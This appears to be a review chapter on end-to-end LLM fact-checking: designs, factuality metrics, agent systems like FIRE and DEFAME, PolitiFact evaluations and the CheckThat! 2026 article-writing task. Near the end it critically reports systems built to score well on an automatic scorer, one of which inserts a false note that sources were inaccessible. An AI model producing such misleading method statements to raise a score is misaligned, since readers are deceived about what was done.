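Most systems in the AVeriTeC contests used a large language model within a fixed sequence of steps. A simpler option is to give the model a claim and ask it for a verdict. Researchers call this end-to-end LLM fact-checking, but they use the term for at least four designs, and results for one may not hold for the others.

### One claim, four designs

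The simplest design puts a claim in a prompt, usually with its source and date, and asks the model for a verdict. An example is the claim, from a viral image in March 2020, that Bernie Sanders "only had 3,444 votes" in Nevada, where he had won the Democratic caucuses two weeks earlier. The model retrieves no evidence, so its verdict and any reasons it gives come only from what it retained from training. The answers can be inconsistent. PolitiFact asked ChatGPT about two quotations that PolitiFact had rated False, one attributed to Kamala Harris and one to Marjorie Taylor Greene. ChatGPT found no record of either, but it called the first "categorically" false and refused to rate the second.

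In the retrieved-text design, a form of retrieval-augmented generation, a separate program adds passages about the Nevada caucuses to the prompt. Evidence retrieval is still its own step, so a researcher can check whether the passages contained the vote count before looking at the verdict.

A model with built-in web search takes the same prompt as a model answering from memory, but the provider's software can search while the model composes its answer. The search still involves writing queries, ranking pages and selecting text, but these steps happen inside a commercial product, and the user sees only the answer and any links it includes.

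At each turn, an agent either writes a search query and receives the results, or gives a verdict. Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, built such an agent from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It could run up to three Google searches, with ten results each. For the Sanders claim, it searched for "Bernie Sanders Nevada 2020 votes count", found a Washington Post entry that listed 6,788 for Sanders, and answered False. The verdict is right, but the 6,788 are county convention delegates, while Sanders won tens of thousands of votes.

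| Design | What writes the query | When searching stops | What a user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | No search | – | The verdict and stated reasons |
| Retrieved text | A separate program | After a set number of passages | The passages as well |
| Built-in search | The provider's system | The provider's system determines it | Any links in the answer |
| Agent | The model | When the model gives a verdict or reaches a limit | Every query and result, if the program keeps a record |

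The agent's queries serve the same purpose as the question-construction step that Vlachos and Riedel proposed in 2014 and that later schemes dropped. None of the four designs covers claim detection, so someone still has to choose the claim and supply it in a form that makes sense on its own.

### Splitting long answers into small claims

Language models also produce claims that need checking. A chatbot's biography of a minor politician may contain dozens, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole text would be of little use. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore split each answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and calculated

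FActScore = atomic facts that the source supports / all atomic facts in the answer

One system generated a sentence saying that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, but Wikipedia gives the date as November 2020. If the sentence is split into "Teixeira became an American citizen" and "this happened in November 2023", it scores 1/2 because Wikipedia supports only the first claim.

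Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers about $4 per biography to check every fact against Wikipedia. The share of facts that Wikipedia supported was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, which searches the web. ChatGPT's share fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Perplexity gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a citation did not indicate that a sentence was accurate.

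Min and colleagues also built an automatic version to avoid the cost of human checking. One model splits the answer into facts, a retriever fetches Wikipedia passages, and a second model judges each fact. They report an error below 2%, but this is the difference between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, so facts wrongly accepted can cancel out facts wrongly rejected. Labelling facts at random gave an error of only 7.5 points for InstructGPT, because its human score was close to 50%. No single variant of the method stayed below 2% for all three systems, and the one that came within 0.4 points for ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for Perplexity. The method is therefore better suited to ranking systems than to finding the wrong sentences in an answer.

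FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally and that the source never contradicts itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later version built on open models, keeps these assumptions. They suit biographies reasonably well but would fail for many political claims. The score also doesn't account for omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate short biography of Mary I of England that leaves out how she regained her place in the succession.

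SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, replaces Wikipedia with Google. It splits an answer into facts, runs a series of searches for each one and then decides whether the results support it. According to *HalluLens* (2025), its designers used GPT-3.5 and scored answers with F1@K, which adds a form of recall based on K, the length people prefer, measured in facts. A model therefore can't get a high score by stating only two safe facts. If K is 64 and an answer contains 40 facts, of which 30 are supported, its precision is 30/40, its recall is 30/64 and its F1@K is 0.58.

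*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 84% of facts. A rival method that searched once per fact, mostly in Wikipedia, did better than SAFE, which searched five times, and cost less than a seventh as much. The paper suggests that SAFE did worse because Google's short extracts often lack context and its repeated searches returned many duplicates.

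### FIRE: searching only when unsure

SAFE runs the same number of searches for an obvious fact as for an obscure one. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lets the model stop searching early. It gives the model a claim and any evidence found so far. If the model is confident, it answers true or false. Otherwise it writes a search query, the program adds the results to the evidence, and the model decides again whether to answer or search. After a fixed number of rounds, it must answer.

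Xie and colleagues compared FIRE with SAFE on 559 small claims from three datasets, mostly statements taken from chatbot answers:

| | F1 on false claims: FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck | Total cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 | $9.27 | 4.6 |
| FIRE, GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 | $3.95 | 1.3 |
| FIRE without search, GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 | $1.70 | 1.0 |
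| SAFE, GPT-4o mini | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.64 | $3.36 | 4.3 |
| FIRE, GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.70 | $0.34 | 1.3 |
| FIRE without search, GPT-4o mini | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.63 | $0.11 | 1.3 |

FIRE was about as accurate as SAFE overall and much cheaper. With GPT-4o mini, it cost about 0.06 cents per claim. The paper's main figures, a 7.6-fold reduction in model costs and a 16.5-fold reduction in search costs, are averages over several rival systems. Compared with SAFE alone, with both systems using GPT-4o mini, the reductions were about 3-fold and 15-fold.

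However, GPT-4o did slightly better without search on two of the three datasets. These datasets evidently contain many facts that a large model has already learned in training, so they are a poor test of a method for finding evidence. They also contain many errors. Xie and colleagues examined 135 failures and traced 44 to the datasets, which included "claims" that consisted only of a name. They attributed another 50 to missing or wrong knowledge, 26 to faulty or overly strict reasoning and 15 to disputed questions.

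The obvious weakness of FIRE's stopping rule is that a model can be confident and wrong. Sixteen of the 135 failures came from false information in the model's memory. Xie and colleagues tried forcing at least one search per claim, but this nearly doubled the search cost without improving accuracy. The result might differ for recent events, where the model's memory is out of date.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* tested a FIRE-style agent on real claims. On 63 AVeriTeC claims, accuracy was 38.1% with a single search and 47.6% with the agent, a gain of six claims. The agent's second round also retrieved eight passages instead of three, so some of the gain may come from having more text. On 55 climate claims, the agent got two fewer right than the single search. When the same model received the annotators' evidence, its accuracy rose to 87.3% on AVeriTeC and 70.9% on the climate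 claims. The paper concludes that retrieval is the limiting factor for agents too. The AVeriTeC results support this convincingly, but the model still got 29% of the climate claims wrong when given the annotators' evidence.

### DEFAME: six stages and several tools

DEFAME (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) is an agent that checks claims, with or without images, in six stages. A large language model plans which tools to use, and DEFAME runs them. The tools are web search, image search, reverse image search and a program that estimates where a photograph was taken. The model then summarises the results, discusses the claim using them and chooses a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough information", DEFAME returns to planning, for up to three rounds in all. Finally, the model writes a short justification. An adapted version called InFact won the 2024 AVeriTeC contest.

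One claim used to test DEFAME was a photograph said to show the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, "being dragged into a car after being shot". GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step without retrieving evidence, labelled the claim refuted because it had no record of such an event. The shooting took place in May 2024, after its training data ended. DEFAME found reports by CNN, Vatican News and Al Jazeera and labelled the claim supported. Its location tool suggested Poland or the Czech Republic, but the model gave that result little weight.

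To test this more widely, Braun and colleagues collected 300 claims from November 2023 to January 2025, all later than GPT-4o's training cutoff of October 2023. DEFAME excluded fact-checking sites and, when the claim's date was available, any pages published after that date.

| Accuracy | AVeriTeC development set | 300 newer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always "refuted" | 61.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o from memory | 62.1% | 35.2% |
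| DEFAME with GPT-4o | 70.5% | 69.7% |
| DEFAME with GPT-4o mini | 68.8% | 47.7% |

The first row, calculated from the published label counts, shows the score for giving every claim the same label. On the older claims, GPT-4o working from memory barely beat that baseline. On the newer ones it scored below the baseline, partly because it often replied that it lacked information, which was the correct label for only 21 of the 300 claims. On the other claims such replies counted as errors, although they are often the most sensible ones for a model without evidence.

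Braun and colleagues also removed parts of DEFAME to see which mattered. On the newer claims, accuracy fell to 59.7% without web search and to 63.3% with only one round. It fell to 67.0% without the discussion stage and to 68.0% when the system ran every tool once instead of planning. These last two drops are small enough to be due to chance. Replacing GPT-4o with its smaller version lowered accuracy by 22 points, more than removing any single part did.

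On claims with images, DEFAME took about four minutes and cost 13 cents per claim, while GPT-4o without retrieving evidence took six seconds and cost less than a cent. DEFAME is far cheaper than a professional fact-checker, but Braun and colleagues acknowledge that its output is not yet as good.

### Six ratings or two

Early tests on PolitiFact claims often produced good or poor results depending on how the same answers were scored. Hoes, Altay and Bermeo (2023) gave PolitiFact statements to an early GPT model without search. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* that the model's accuracy was nearly 70% when the ratings were merged into true and false. On the full scale, it ranged from 10% for True statements to 47% for Mostly True ones.

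Quelle and Bovet scored every answer both ways. They took 500 claims for each of the six ratings and removed PolitiFact's own pages from the search results. Averaging their figures over the six ratings gives:

| | Two ratings | Six ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 from memory | 64% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 with search | 73% | 28% |
| GPT-4 from memory | 75% | 37% |
| GPT-4 with search | 78% | 34% |

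Search helped GPT-4 a little according to the first column, but made it slightly worse according to the second. Even the first comparison is unreliable, because the models could also answer "uncertain" and the published accuracies seem to leave those answers out. Half of the claims were false, and GPT-4 supposedly recognised 83% of these from memory. Yet it called only 23% of all claims false, so it must have declined to judge many of them. The two GPT-4 rows therefore probably cover different sets of claims.

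Merging the ratings into two also changes which mistakes count. Trump said in 2016 that the Obama administration had paid Iran "$400 million in ransom payment cash". The agent rated the claim Half True, while PolitiFact had rated it Mostly False, one step lower. With two ratings this counts as an error, because the dividing line falls between Half True and Mostly False, but rating a Pants on Fire claim Mostly False counts as correct even though those ratings are two steps apart.

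Even an exact match with PolitiFact's rating does not guarantee good reasoning. In April 2016 Trump said that Ted Cruz was "mathematically out of winning the race" for the Republican nomination. The agent searched three times and answered Mostly True, as PolitiFact had, but argued that Cruz was technically still in the race because Trump had not yet reached 1,237 delegates. It did not make the calculation that decides the matter, PolitiFact's comparison of the 678 delegates Cruz needed with the 674 still to be won.

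### Fifteen models on PolitiFact's scale

DeVerna and colleagues ran a broader test with newer models. They collected 24,611 PolitiFact ratings from 2007 to October 2024 and tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Some were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and some could search the web. Each prompt gave the claim, the speaker and definitions of the six ratings, and also allowed "not enough information". The main results cover 6,137 claims:

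| Macro-F1 on six ratings | Claim only | With six PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard models** | | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
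| **Reasoning models** | | |
| o3-mini | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| o1 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| **With web search** | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini Search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o Search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32 when answering from memory. GPT-4o gave the right rating for 27% of claims, fewer than the 31% it would have got by always answering "false". Its macro-F1 was still well above the 0.08 that this constant answer would have scored. Most of these claims had been online for years with PolitiFact's verdict attached, so many were probably in the training data, but the models evidently could not reproduce the ratings reliably.

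Reasoning models gained at most 0.12 over similar standard models, and in one case scored 0.03 lower. Search added 0.50 for GPT-4o and about 0.35 for GPT-4o mini, but lowered both Gemini scores. DeVerna and colleagues describe the overall benefit of search as moderate and note that the Gemini models almost never cited a web page, which suggests that these models made little use of it.

### Summaries that contain the verdict

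The scores in the last column are for models that were given summaries from a database built by DeVerna and colleagues. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to summarise each PolitiFact article and stored 24,451 of these summaries. For each claim, a program retrieved the three, six or nine most similar summaries and added them to the prompt. GPT-4o's macro-F1 rose to 0.90, and the average improvement over all models and settings was 233%.

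Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the database included the fact-check of the claim being tested. With six summaries, the right one was present for 98% of claims. The model therefore had to recognise which summary matched the claim and copy its rating. This is claim matching, so the result does not show that a model can check a claim nobody has checked before.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that leading models "can map evidence to correct labels when quality information is present". Their experiment cannot establish this, because the summaries they gave the models included the verdicts. They could have tested it by deleting the verdicts or by withholding each claim's own fact-check, but they report neither test. The earlier results for LIAR-PLUS, where a classifier received the journalist's reasons without the verdict sentence, suggest that removing the verdicts could make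 a large difference, though that classifier was far weaker than GPT-4o.

Some models had trouble even copying an answer from the prompt. Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.38, although its prompt nearly always contained the answer. GPT-4o gave the right rating for 86% of claims. The best system, GPT-4o Search with summaries, identified only 64% of the Pants on Fire claims, but it was right whenever it used that rating.

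The same problem affects the results for web search. GPT-4o Search linked to PolitiFact's article on the exact claim in 46% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini Search in 44%. Their scores of 0.76 and 0.57 therefore also reflect their ability to find existing fact-checks. Quelle and Bovet had blocked PolitiFact's pages, which may be one reason search helped their models much less.

The case for curated sources is partly independent of the disputed conclusion. DeVerna and colleagues argue that access to the right text matters more than a model's reasoning ability, and that a designer can control the quality of a database but not that of the open web. Adding the summaries improved every model, including those that could already search. The researchers recommend that web search tools prioritize high-quality fact-checking material. They acknowledge that a larger database would have to cover many subjects,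 stay up to date and handle conflicting evidence, and that they did not test breaking news.

In a few cases, the program failed to retrieve the matching summary, and these cases are the most like a new claim. The models were instructed to answer "not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant, but they often gave a rating when the matching summary was missing and sometimes abstained when it was there. Some of the ratings given without the matching summary could be justified, since a summary of a similar claim may occasionally have been enough for a verdict. Still, a newsroom checking a new claim would want the system to report that it had found nothing relevant.

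### What the search models cited

About 64% of GPT-4o Search's answers included at least one link. Both GPT search models cited fact-checking sites most often, followed by news organisations and government sites. PolitiFact was the most cited source, and the top ten also included FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN.

DeVerna and colleagues scored the cited sites for reliability, using NewsGuard ratings, and for political leaning. Most had high reliability scores, and they leaned left even after the researchers removed PolitiFact. The leaning score is based on who shared a site on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, and runs from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). It describes a site's audience and does not show that the cited pages were biased. The researchers leave open whether the pattern comes from the models, the search tools or a link between reliability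 and audience in the media as a whole, but they warn that it could reduce trust in systems presented as neutral judges.

### Newer models and newer claims

The models DeVerna and colleagues tested all date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones are much better. The tested models' scores from memory are therefore not good estimates for current models.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of newer models in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*. They collected 901 claims that fact-checkers had examined between October and December 2025 and gave them to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5. They suspected that even new claims might not require new evidence, so they had each model write a fact-checking article from memory and compared its evidence with that in the professional article. Between 17% and 29% of the claims passed a similarity threshold,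 so the model could probably have produced much of the evidence for them without searching. That may also explain why Quelle and Bovet saw no sudden drop in accuracy after their models' training data ended.

He et al. removed the claims that any of the six models could cover from memory, then tested the models as agents with search. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, but no model reached a macro-F1 of 56%. On the full sets of claims, memory had raised scores by as much as 11 points and changed the ranking of the models.

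This is good evidence that new claims remain hard, with some reservations. The best similarity measure agreed with human judgements on only 82% of a sample, so the filter wrongly removed some claims and wrongly kept others. The removed claims may also have been easier for other reasons, such as having better-known subjects. Using an old fact to check a new claim is useful, so the filtered score is lower than what a fact-checker would see in practice. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, have not disclosed when their models' training data ended, so some of the claims may not have been new to those two models.

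*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* includes a test of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, on 2,159 PolitiFact claims. With the ratings merged into two classes and Half True left out, the model's macro-F1 was 0.725. It correctly classified 91% of the false claims but only 66% of the true ones. Since 91% of the claims were false, these figures imply that only about 42% of the claims it labelled true were actually true. The test did not exclude claims made before the model was trained.

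*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests even newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna with its built-in search, on 225 facts whose values changed after the models' training ended. A model relying on memory would therefore give an outdated answer. These are single facts, such as details from drug labels, and take less interpretation than a political claim like the one about "the typical 401(k)".

No published study seems to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on PolitiFact's six ratings using only claims made after their training and blocking existing fact-checks. Nobody has shown how much of the improvement in models since early 2025 carries over to that task. A fair test would also have to record what each model retrieved, since a fact-check that slipped through could explain a high score.

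### One model or separate steps

Accuracy depends more on finding good evidence than on whether the task is given to one model or split into separate steps. DEFAME beat GPT-4o by 34 points on newer claims, but GPT-4o had no search, so the comparison is weak evidence for the value of DEFAME's six stages. Removing the planning or discussion stage lowered DEFAME's accuracy on those claims by less than three points. A fairer comparison would give the same model built-in search and block the same websites. Repeated searching appears to help, and both DEFAME and FIRE let the model decide whether to search again.

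Having a model answer from memory, without searching, is the cheapest option but the wrong one for recent events. Among systems that search, cost depends mainly on the model's size and how much text it processes. At DEFAME's 13 cents per claim, checking a million posts would cost $130,000 a day. FIRE with GPT-4o mini would cost about $600 a day, though its test claims were much simpler and had no images. These are 2024 prices, and the gap between the two systems is more informative than either total.

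Separate steps clearly make a verdict easier to trace, provided that the program keeps its records. In a study with 185 ratings of reports on 36 claims, people found DEFAME's reports no more coherent than GPT-4o's answers from memory, but judged that DEFAME's evidence justified the verdict significantly better. A model with built-in search may provide links, but a link does not show which sentence the model relied on. Quelle and Bovet's agent kept the search result behind its verdict on Sanders, so a reader can see that it confused delegates with votes, a mistake that is not apparent from the words "more than 3,444 votes" in its final answer.

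The same records make faults easier to find. Braun and colleagues sorted 119 of DEFAME's errors into confusion between similar labels, missed evidence, faulty reasoning, premature verdicts and wrong labels in the data. In one kind of premature verdict, DEFAME supported a claim as soon as it found any image that fitted the text, even if it was not the image in the claim. A designer can correct that by changing one instruction. When a single model does the whole task, researchers usually locate a fault by making one step separate again. *Retrieved but Not Read* does this by giving each model the same fixed list of ten search results, so that differences between models cannot come from the search engine. In FIRE, Xie and colleagues merged the verdict and the next query into one step to save money. They call this a limitation because a separate estimate of confidence would be easier to interpret.

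## Explaining the verdict and writing the fact-check

A log of queries and search results helps a designer trace the cause of a wrong verdict, but readers need reasons they can follow. Vlachos and Riedel left such reasons out of their task, and Guo and colleagues later made justification a separate step.

A label without an explanation gives a doubtful reader no reasons to evaluate. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2024), in *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking*, warn that it may even strengthen belief in a false claim. A Polish fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that labelling statements true or false without any explanation "would be censorship". Explanations also make correction possible by letting readers dispute a particular step, as with the questions and answers behind AVeriTeC's verdict on US emissions.

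Explanations can also do harm. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which two kinds of explanation did not change how ordinary readers judged news stories, but made them more likely to rely on the system when it was wrong.

### Highlighting, extracting and writing

The simplest kind of explanation highlights the words in the claim and evidence that the model weighted most. For the claim that the director of the film *Legend* is English, it might highlight "only holds a U.S. citizenship" in a passage about Brian Helgeland. The reader still has to work out how those words bear on the claim, and researchers dispute whether such weights show what determined the verdict.

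Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, extracted whole sentences from the journalist's article. They used LIAR-PLUS, in which the articles average 904 words and their closing summaries 89. For each article, a program first picked four sentences that overlapped closely with the summary, as measured by ROUGE-2, an F1 score over pairs of neighbouring words. A small transformer then learned to pick such sentences without seeing the summary. Another model learned to predict PolitiFact's rating from the same article. In a joint version, the two models shared some layers, and training minimised a weighted sum of their errors:

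joint loss = 0.9 × explanation loss + 0.1 × verdict loss

The weights made the two losses roughly equal. Three annotators ranked the explanations for 40 claims. In a separate test, pairs of annotators tried to infer from an explanation whether the claim was true or false.

| | Trained separately | Trained jointly | Journalist's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-way verdict, macro-F1 | 0.313 | 0.323 | 0.443 |
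| ROUGE-2 overlap with the summary | 13.5 | 12.9 | – |
| Average rank for coverage (1 is best) | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.48 |
| Average overall rank (1 is best) | 2.03 | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| Both annotators inferred the right verdict | 23.7% | 30.0% | 40.3% |

Atanasova and colleagues concluded that joint training improves both the verdict and the explanation, but the evidence for this is weak. A one-point difference in macro-F1 on 1,255 test claims could easily be due to chance, the annotators' rankings agreed poorly, and the gap between 23.7% and 30.0% amounts to about five explanations. Even with the journalist's own summary, the two annotators disagreed 47% of the time, presumably partly because a Half True claim has no obvious place on a two-way scale.

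The experiment shows more convincingly that the automatic measure can disagree with human judgment. The jointly trained system's explanations overlapped less with the journalists' summaries, yet people ranked them higher overall. In one example, Marco Rubio claimed that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The journalist's summary mostly repeated the claim, so the system that matched it more closely repeated the claim too. The jointly trained system scored lower but included the useful fact that 699,924 of the modifications, slightly more than half, had been cancelled.

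Extraction copies sentences from a finished fact-check, so none are invented, but a new claim has no fact-check to copy from. In free generation, a language model writes the reasons from the evidence instead. JustiLM, for example, uses fact-checking articles only in training and afterwards works from retrieved documents. However, generated explanations may contain statements that no source supports.

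### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the system reached its verdict. Suppose a classifier labels the FEVER claim that Sheryl Lee "has yet to appear in a film as of 2016" as refuted because "yet to" usually signals a false claim. A second program then finds her Wikipedia page and writes that the claim is false because she appeared in *Café Society* that year. This explanation is true and plausible but not faithful, because the classifier did not use the page. Even if the page listed no films, the classifier would still label the claim refuted.

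Human raters like those in Atanasova and colleagues' study cannot detect this problem because they see only the text. When the study's two models were trained separately, the one that selected the sentences had no connection with the one that selected the veracity rating, so the explanation could be faithful only by accident.

Eldifrawi and colleagues classify systems by how they connect the verdict and the justification. When separate models produce the two, they may contradict each other. Writing the justification after the verdict makes them consistent, but the justification then argues for a conclusion already decided. A joint model produces both together. Other systems write the justification first, by splitting the claim into parts and checking each one. For the claim that the director of *Interstellar* was born in 1960, such a system would establish that Christopher Nolan directed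 the film, find that he was born in 1970 and conclude that the claim is false. This order gives the best chance of a faithful explanation when fixed rules derive the verdict from the written steps. When a language model writes both the steps and the verdict, the steps may not determine the verdict.

### What fact-checkers want to see

In June and July 2024, Warren and colleagues interviewed ten professionals from five continents for about an hour each. Eight worked for fact-checking organisations and two were freelance investigative journalists. The researchers asked them to go through a recent fact-check and say what they needed to know about any software they used.

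Participants wanted different explanations for different steps. For claim detection, most cared little about how a tool worked, since a poor suggestion wastes only a moment. For evidence, they wanted to know which sources the tool had checked, why it considered a document relevant and which passage mattered. For verdicts, they wanted to see how the evidence led to the conclusion and what information was missing, so that they could ask an expert for it. Seven participants also wanted to know about a tool's origins, especially its training data, to judge when to rely on it.

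Several participants found confidence percentages unhelpful. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one asked. Another wanted the tool to explain why its confidence was low, for example because a key report came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted.

Existing explanations fall short of what fact-checkers need. They usually cover only why the evidence fits the verdict, while fact-checkers also want to retrace the search. They take the same form for every verdict, although a half-true claim needs more context than a false one. Many draw on news reports or Wikipedia, while fact-checkers look for official records and original data. Technical detail doesn't solve the problem either. One participant had received a 20-page academic paper on deep learning to explain a tool and could not understand it.

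Participants disagreed about whether explanations must be faithful to how the tool works. Three wanted explanations they could easily pass on to readers, even if these did not represent the tool's inner workings. An American journalist who trains others worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Fact-checkers' own articles are also incomplete records. Some participants could not say exactly how they reach a verdict, and one contrasted the chaos of research with the orderly article that follows.

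Those articles are trustworthy because readers can open the sources and repeat the check, which all ten participants considered important. An automated system could meet the same standard by listing the queries it actually ran, the sources it used and the inferences it made. A fact-checker could then confirm an individual verdict, but could not tell whether the system had relied on a shortcut that would fail on another claim. The interviews covered only ten volunteers, all in English, so they show what some fact-checkers need but not how common each need is.

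### QRAFT and the full article

Fact-checkers publish whole articles, in which they must also tell readers where a claim came from and why it matters. Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, interviewed experts from fact-checking organisations about this work and built QRAFT to imitate it. One language model agent extracts facts from the evidence and drafts an outline, a second writes the article, and a third questions the second and lists edits.

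QRAFT did well on automatic measures. MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where it was developed, reports in *New agentic framework tests whether AI can write fact-checking articles* (2026) that QRAFT cited more than 90% of the available evidence, compared with about 30% for GPT-4o-mini writing an article in one pass.

Professional fact-checkers were less impressed. They rated articles on 12 climate claims without knowing who or what had written them, and judged the expert-written ones closest to publishable. QRAFT came second, ahead of the two other automated systems, but its articles still needed substantial editing. Some included irrelevant details, and others presented relevant facts without explaining what they implied about the claim.

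The experts also doubted that a finished draft would save much time, because a fact-checker would have to compare every argument with its sources, which takes nearly as long as writing the article. They did find the drafts useful for ideas about structure. The test covered only twelve claims on one subject. QRAFT ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so current models may well write better articles, but better prose alone would not reduce checking time.

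### CheckThat! 2026 Task 3

CheckThat! Lab's *Task 3* (2026) introduced article writing as a CheckThat! task. Systems receive a claim, its verdict and the documents that the fact-checkers consulted, so the systems do not have to find evidence or reach a verdict. They must write a full article with a source after each statement that draws on evidence. One example is a claim about a report that Greta Thunberg's real name is Ghazala Bhat, with the verdict "false" and four links to social media.

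The training and validation data, about 29,000 claims together, come from WatClaimCheck, a collection of claims with published fact-checks and their sources. The test set has 1,158 claims in English, with an average of 7.8 sources each. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* had planned a secondary ranking in which a language model would compare the quality of the writing, but the final task page lists only four automatic measures. Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, define them as follows:

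- **Entailment** compares the article with the journalist's. The scorer splits both into chunks, finds the best match for each chunk in the other article and averages the results in both directions.
- **Citation recall** is the share of cited sentences that their sources, taken together, support.
- **Citation precision** also requires that every source cited for a sentence be necessary.
- **Evidence coverage** is the share of the supplied sources that the article cites anywhere.

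The final score is the average of four scores: entailment, citation recall, citation precision and coverage. Suppose an article cites three of four sources, one per sentence, and two of the three sentences are supported. Recall and precision are both 2/3, because a sentence's only source is always necessary. Coverage is 3/4. With an entailment score of 0.30, the final score is (0.30 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.75)/4, or about 0.60. When each cited sentence has only one source, recall and precision are equal, so the average counts the same result twice. Uncited sentences do not affect the citation scores.

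Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, reproduce the results for all 11 teams. These are the top three, two others that illustrate the trade-offs, and the organisers' baseline, which simply prompted GPT-5-mini:

| Team (rank) | Entailment | Citation precision | Citation recall | Coverage | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider (1) | 0.278 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.563 | 0.546 |
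| UTS (2) | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.996 | 0.484 |
| DS@GT (3) | 0.295 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.902 | 0.428 |
| UCPH RMT (5) | 0.364 | 0.144 | 0.174 | 0.993 | 0.419 |
| SourceMinds (8) | 0.245 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.394 | 0.329 |
| Baseline | 0.298 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.272 |

The winner's articles matched the journalists' articles less closely than the baseline's did. Its lead came from citations. Galat and Rizoiu suspect the winner left out citations the scorer would probably reject. That would explain its low coverage, but they did not test this.

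### Scoring well without writing well

Galat and Rizoiu came second with a system that generates little text of its own. It writes an opening sentence, a closing sentence and, for each source, a line of the form "According to [website], [sentence copied from the page]". A small language model checks whether the page supports the copied sentence, and if it does not, the program tries the next sentence. The official scorer uses the same model and prompt.

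When Galat and Rizoiu had larger language models write the article, the score fell by 0.026 in one test and 0.070 in another, but these tests covered only 29 and 50 claims. Choosing the sentences most relevant to the claim also worked less well than taking the first usable sentence on each page, because the scorer's model rejected the relevant sentences more often. Galat and Rizoiu acknowledge that their templates do not produce the fluent prose that fact-checking needs.

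The third-placed system, described in *A Verdict-Anchored Pipeline for Generating Fact-Checking Articles* (Truong and Tian, 2026), used an 8-billion-parameter model to write the article. About 92% of its lead over the baseline came from coverage. Part of that coverage came from a sentence the program added after the model had finished, saying that certain sources "were consulted but could not be accessed". The program had actually set these documents aside because they were nearly empty or had little in common with the claim. Truong and Tian acknowledge that they added the sentence for the scorer and that it doesn't reflect real engagement with the sources. A reader would take it for an honest note on method, so the explanation is plausible but not faithful.

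### Arguing for a verdict already given

Truong and Tian also found that a prompt built around the verdict raised the average score on 200 development claims from 0.313 to 0.430. Citation recall more than doubled, while entailment rose only from 0.298 to 0.311. They suggest that a model can keep better track of its sources when it does not have to work out a conclusion.

The same design is risky when the verdict is wrong. The system could invent support for the verdict, or it could mislead by selecting only the accurate evidence that fits. For the emissions claim, it could cite the 12% fall between 2007 and 2017 if the verdict was "supported", or stress the 3.4% rise in 2018 if it was "cherrypicking". The citations would be accurate in both articles, so the citation scores could be equally high. The entailment score might favour one of them, but it requires a journalist's article for comparison,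 which does not exist for a new claim.

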